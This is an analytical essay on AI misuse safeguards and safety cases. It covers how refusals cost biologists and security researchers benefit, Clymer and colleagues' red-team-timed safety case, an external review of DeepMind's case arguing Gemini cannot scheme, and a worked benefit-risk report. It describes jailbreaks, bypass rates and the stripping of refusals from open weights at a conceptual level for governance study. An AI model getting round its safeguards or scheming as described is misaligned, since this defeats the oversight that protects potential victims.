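The share of sessions that safeguards interrupt can be a poor measure of the last term. Suppose they block 3% of sessions, mostly those of biologists and security researchers, whose work accounts for 15% of the model's benefit. The safeguards then remove 15% of the benefit, five times what the session count suggests. We can't tell from Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions for Claude Fable 5 how much benefit its safeguards remove, especially as professional biologists could not use the model for their research.

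People can also lose the benefit of a model when a safeguard fails. The US order that followed the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June covered only foreign access, but ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take its models offline for everyone for more than two weeks. Nearly all of the customers who lost access because of the jailbreak had presumably never tried to misuse a model.

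### From test results to a claim about risk

Someone still has to explain how a set of test results supports a claim about residual risk. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument that engineers use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues trace its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The writer starts with the overall claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. A reader who rejects the conclusion should be able to point to the claim that fails.

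*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work for an imaginary AI assistant that would help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper's top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. To support this claim, the paper compares the risk in three cases: no assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them.

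Experts write a set of requests that a real attacker would need to make. Paid red-teamers then try to get them answered, and the developer records how long each tester takes. A separate test estimates how much time attackers would lose when the developer bans their accounts. The result is an estimate of how much time the safeguards add to an attack.

The next step turns time into risk. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day when there are no safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

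chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q days

Attackers can still get the same help, but it takes longer, and some will give up first. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the attacker completes the work, and no chance otherwise.

| | Days needed | Attempts that last long enough | Successes to expect |
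|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the 0.1 successes a year that would happen anyway leaves 3.9 a year that the assistant adds without safeguards and 0.4 with them. These invented figures give both halves of a two-stage disclosure in the same unit, whereas a capability score and a refusal rate are in different units. The hardest number to find is how long people would persist, so Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for it. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

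Their safety case also covers what happens after release. They simulate a universal jailbreak and assume that the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because attacks take time to prepare. A developer that always repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would stay below the limit. One month would be too slow if an attack took only a few days to prepare.

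One of the main claims in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of their evidence is that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. This is plausible for a model behind an API, the only kind of release the safety case covers, but false for an open-weight model from the day it is released.

### What reviewers found in a real safety case

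A published safety case can still leave out much of what a reader needs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews one that Google DeepMind wrote about scheming, rather than misuse, by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that the model could cause severe harm through scheming only if it had both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It also argued that tests had shown the model lacked these abilities.

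Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They questioned whether severe harm requires such stealth, citing a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. Ordinary checks had failed to stop the update, even though nobody had hidden anything. The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

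Other problems would matter just as much in a safety case about misuse. Google DeepMind did not define severe harm or describe in detail where in the company people would use the model. It did not say how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable, so the reviewers could not assess them. It also did not explain what behaviour would invalidate the argument, although AI developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacked. Barrett and colleagues were unsure whether the company had used the document to decide on a release or had written it only as research, and they praised the company for publishing the case at all.

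Feakins and colleagues object to safety arguments that rest only on tests at release. They warn that a document written so late can easily become what engineers call "paper safety", meaning that it serves only to justify a decision already made. For the same reason, they dispute Bowen and colleagues' account of safety cases, in which a developer needs just one convincing argument and can then stop testing.

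Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. A safety case can't rule out unknown risks, so it may create a false sense of safety where risks are numerous and hard to model. It also needs a limit on risk and someone to check the argument that the system stays within it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' safety frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, and there are no standardised external audits.

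### A two-stage report for an invented model

A two-stage report could avoid several of these faults by stating the harm, the setting, the conditions that would void its conclusion and the date of the next review. Suppose a developer has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Security teams can use it to fix the flaws, and criminals can use it to exploit them. The developer is deciding whether to offer the model through an API or release its weights.

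As in the earlier example, 20 attacks a year would succeed without safeguards, 15 of them by skilled people. We assume that all 20 would fail without the model. Security teams with unrestricted access would use the model to prevent 10 other attacks a year, but the API's safeguards block a tenth of that benefit.

| | API release | Open-weight release | Where the row comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Prevents 9 attacks a year | Prevents 10 attacks a year | Medicines practice |
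| Unmitigated risk | 20 successful attacks a year | 20, or more if further training improves the model | Regulators consider it for medicines, but a required figure is new |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, classifiers and account monitoring | Trained refusals | Medicines practice, as in a risk management plan |
| Evidence that they hold | Bypass rates of 40% for skilled testers and 1% for others; logs show that classifiers check every request | Testers removed the refusals within a day | Attack tests come from abuse-deterrent opioids; tests of removal are new |
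| Residual risk | About 6 successful attacks a year | About 20 | Medicines practice as a judgement; a required figure is new |
| Conditions that would void the judgement | Skilled testers succeed more than half the time, a complete bypass lasts over a month, or some requests go unchecked | Refusals prove removable, which is already true | New as a required list, taken from safety cases and the EU Code |
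| Date of review | Every three months, and before any change to the model or its safeguards | Before release, because later reviews can't recall the weights | Medicines practice, but much faster |

If every attack does the same amount of harm, the benefits of the API release outweigh its harms only with safeguards. Without them, the model would prevent 10 attacks and cause 20, whereas with them it prevents 9 and causes about 6. The FDA reasons the same way when it approves a drug only with a REMS. The open-weight release prevents 10 attacks and causes about 20, so its harms outweigh its benefits.

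The developer can work out the voiding conditions from the same figures. The API release stops being worthwhile if the model causes more than 9 attacks a year. That would happen if skilled attackers got through about 60% of the time, so a limit of 50% leaves some margin. It would also happen if the safeguards failed completely for about 11 weeks a year. A 30-day failure would raise the expected number of attacks from 6 to about 7.

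For the open-weight release, the result depends on how much protection remains after people alter the model. Refusals that testers can remove in a day prevent almost no harm, so the residual risk returns to about 20. The remaining protection would have to stop half of the harm for the residual risk to equal the 10 attacks that security teams prevent, and about 70% to match the API's residual risk.

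Safety engineers prefer to remove a danger from the design. If they can't, they add guards, and they rely on instructions only as a last resort. Ziosi and colleagues apply this order to AI and note that filtering the training data resembles a safer design, if it reliably reduces the risk. Refusals and classifiers are more like guards, which can fail or be removed. However, filtering may not make this model's release do more good than harm, because defenders and attackers need the same knowledge. If it removed half of the harm and half of the benefit, the open-weight release would still cause 10 attacks and prevent 5.

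Passing the benefit-risk test may not be enough for the API release either. A principle common in British safety law requires a company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. If the developer could halve the skilled attackers' success rate, so that the model caused about 3 attacks a year instead of 6, it would have to do so unless the cost was grossly disproportionate, even though the benefits already outweigh the harms.

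The totals also don't show who is affected. The 9 attacks that the model prevents might all be on large hospitals with their own security teams, while the 6 it causes might be on small hospitals that never used it. There would be 3 fewer attacks overall, but the small hospitals, which had no part in the decision, would be worse off.

A real developer would know these numbers much less precisely. If the unmitigated risk could be from 10 to 40 attacks a year, the same safeguards would leave between 3 and 12. The API release would be clearly worthwhile at the low end of that range and harmful at the high end, so the report would have to give the whole range and explain why the developer would accept the high end.
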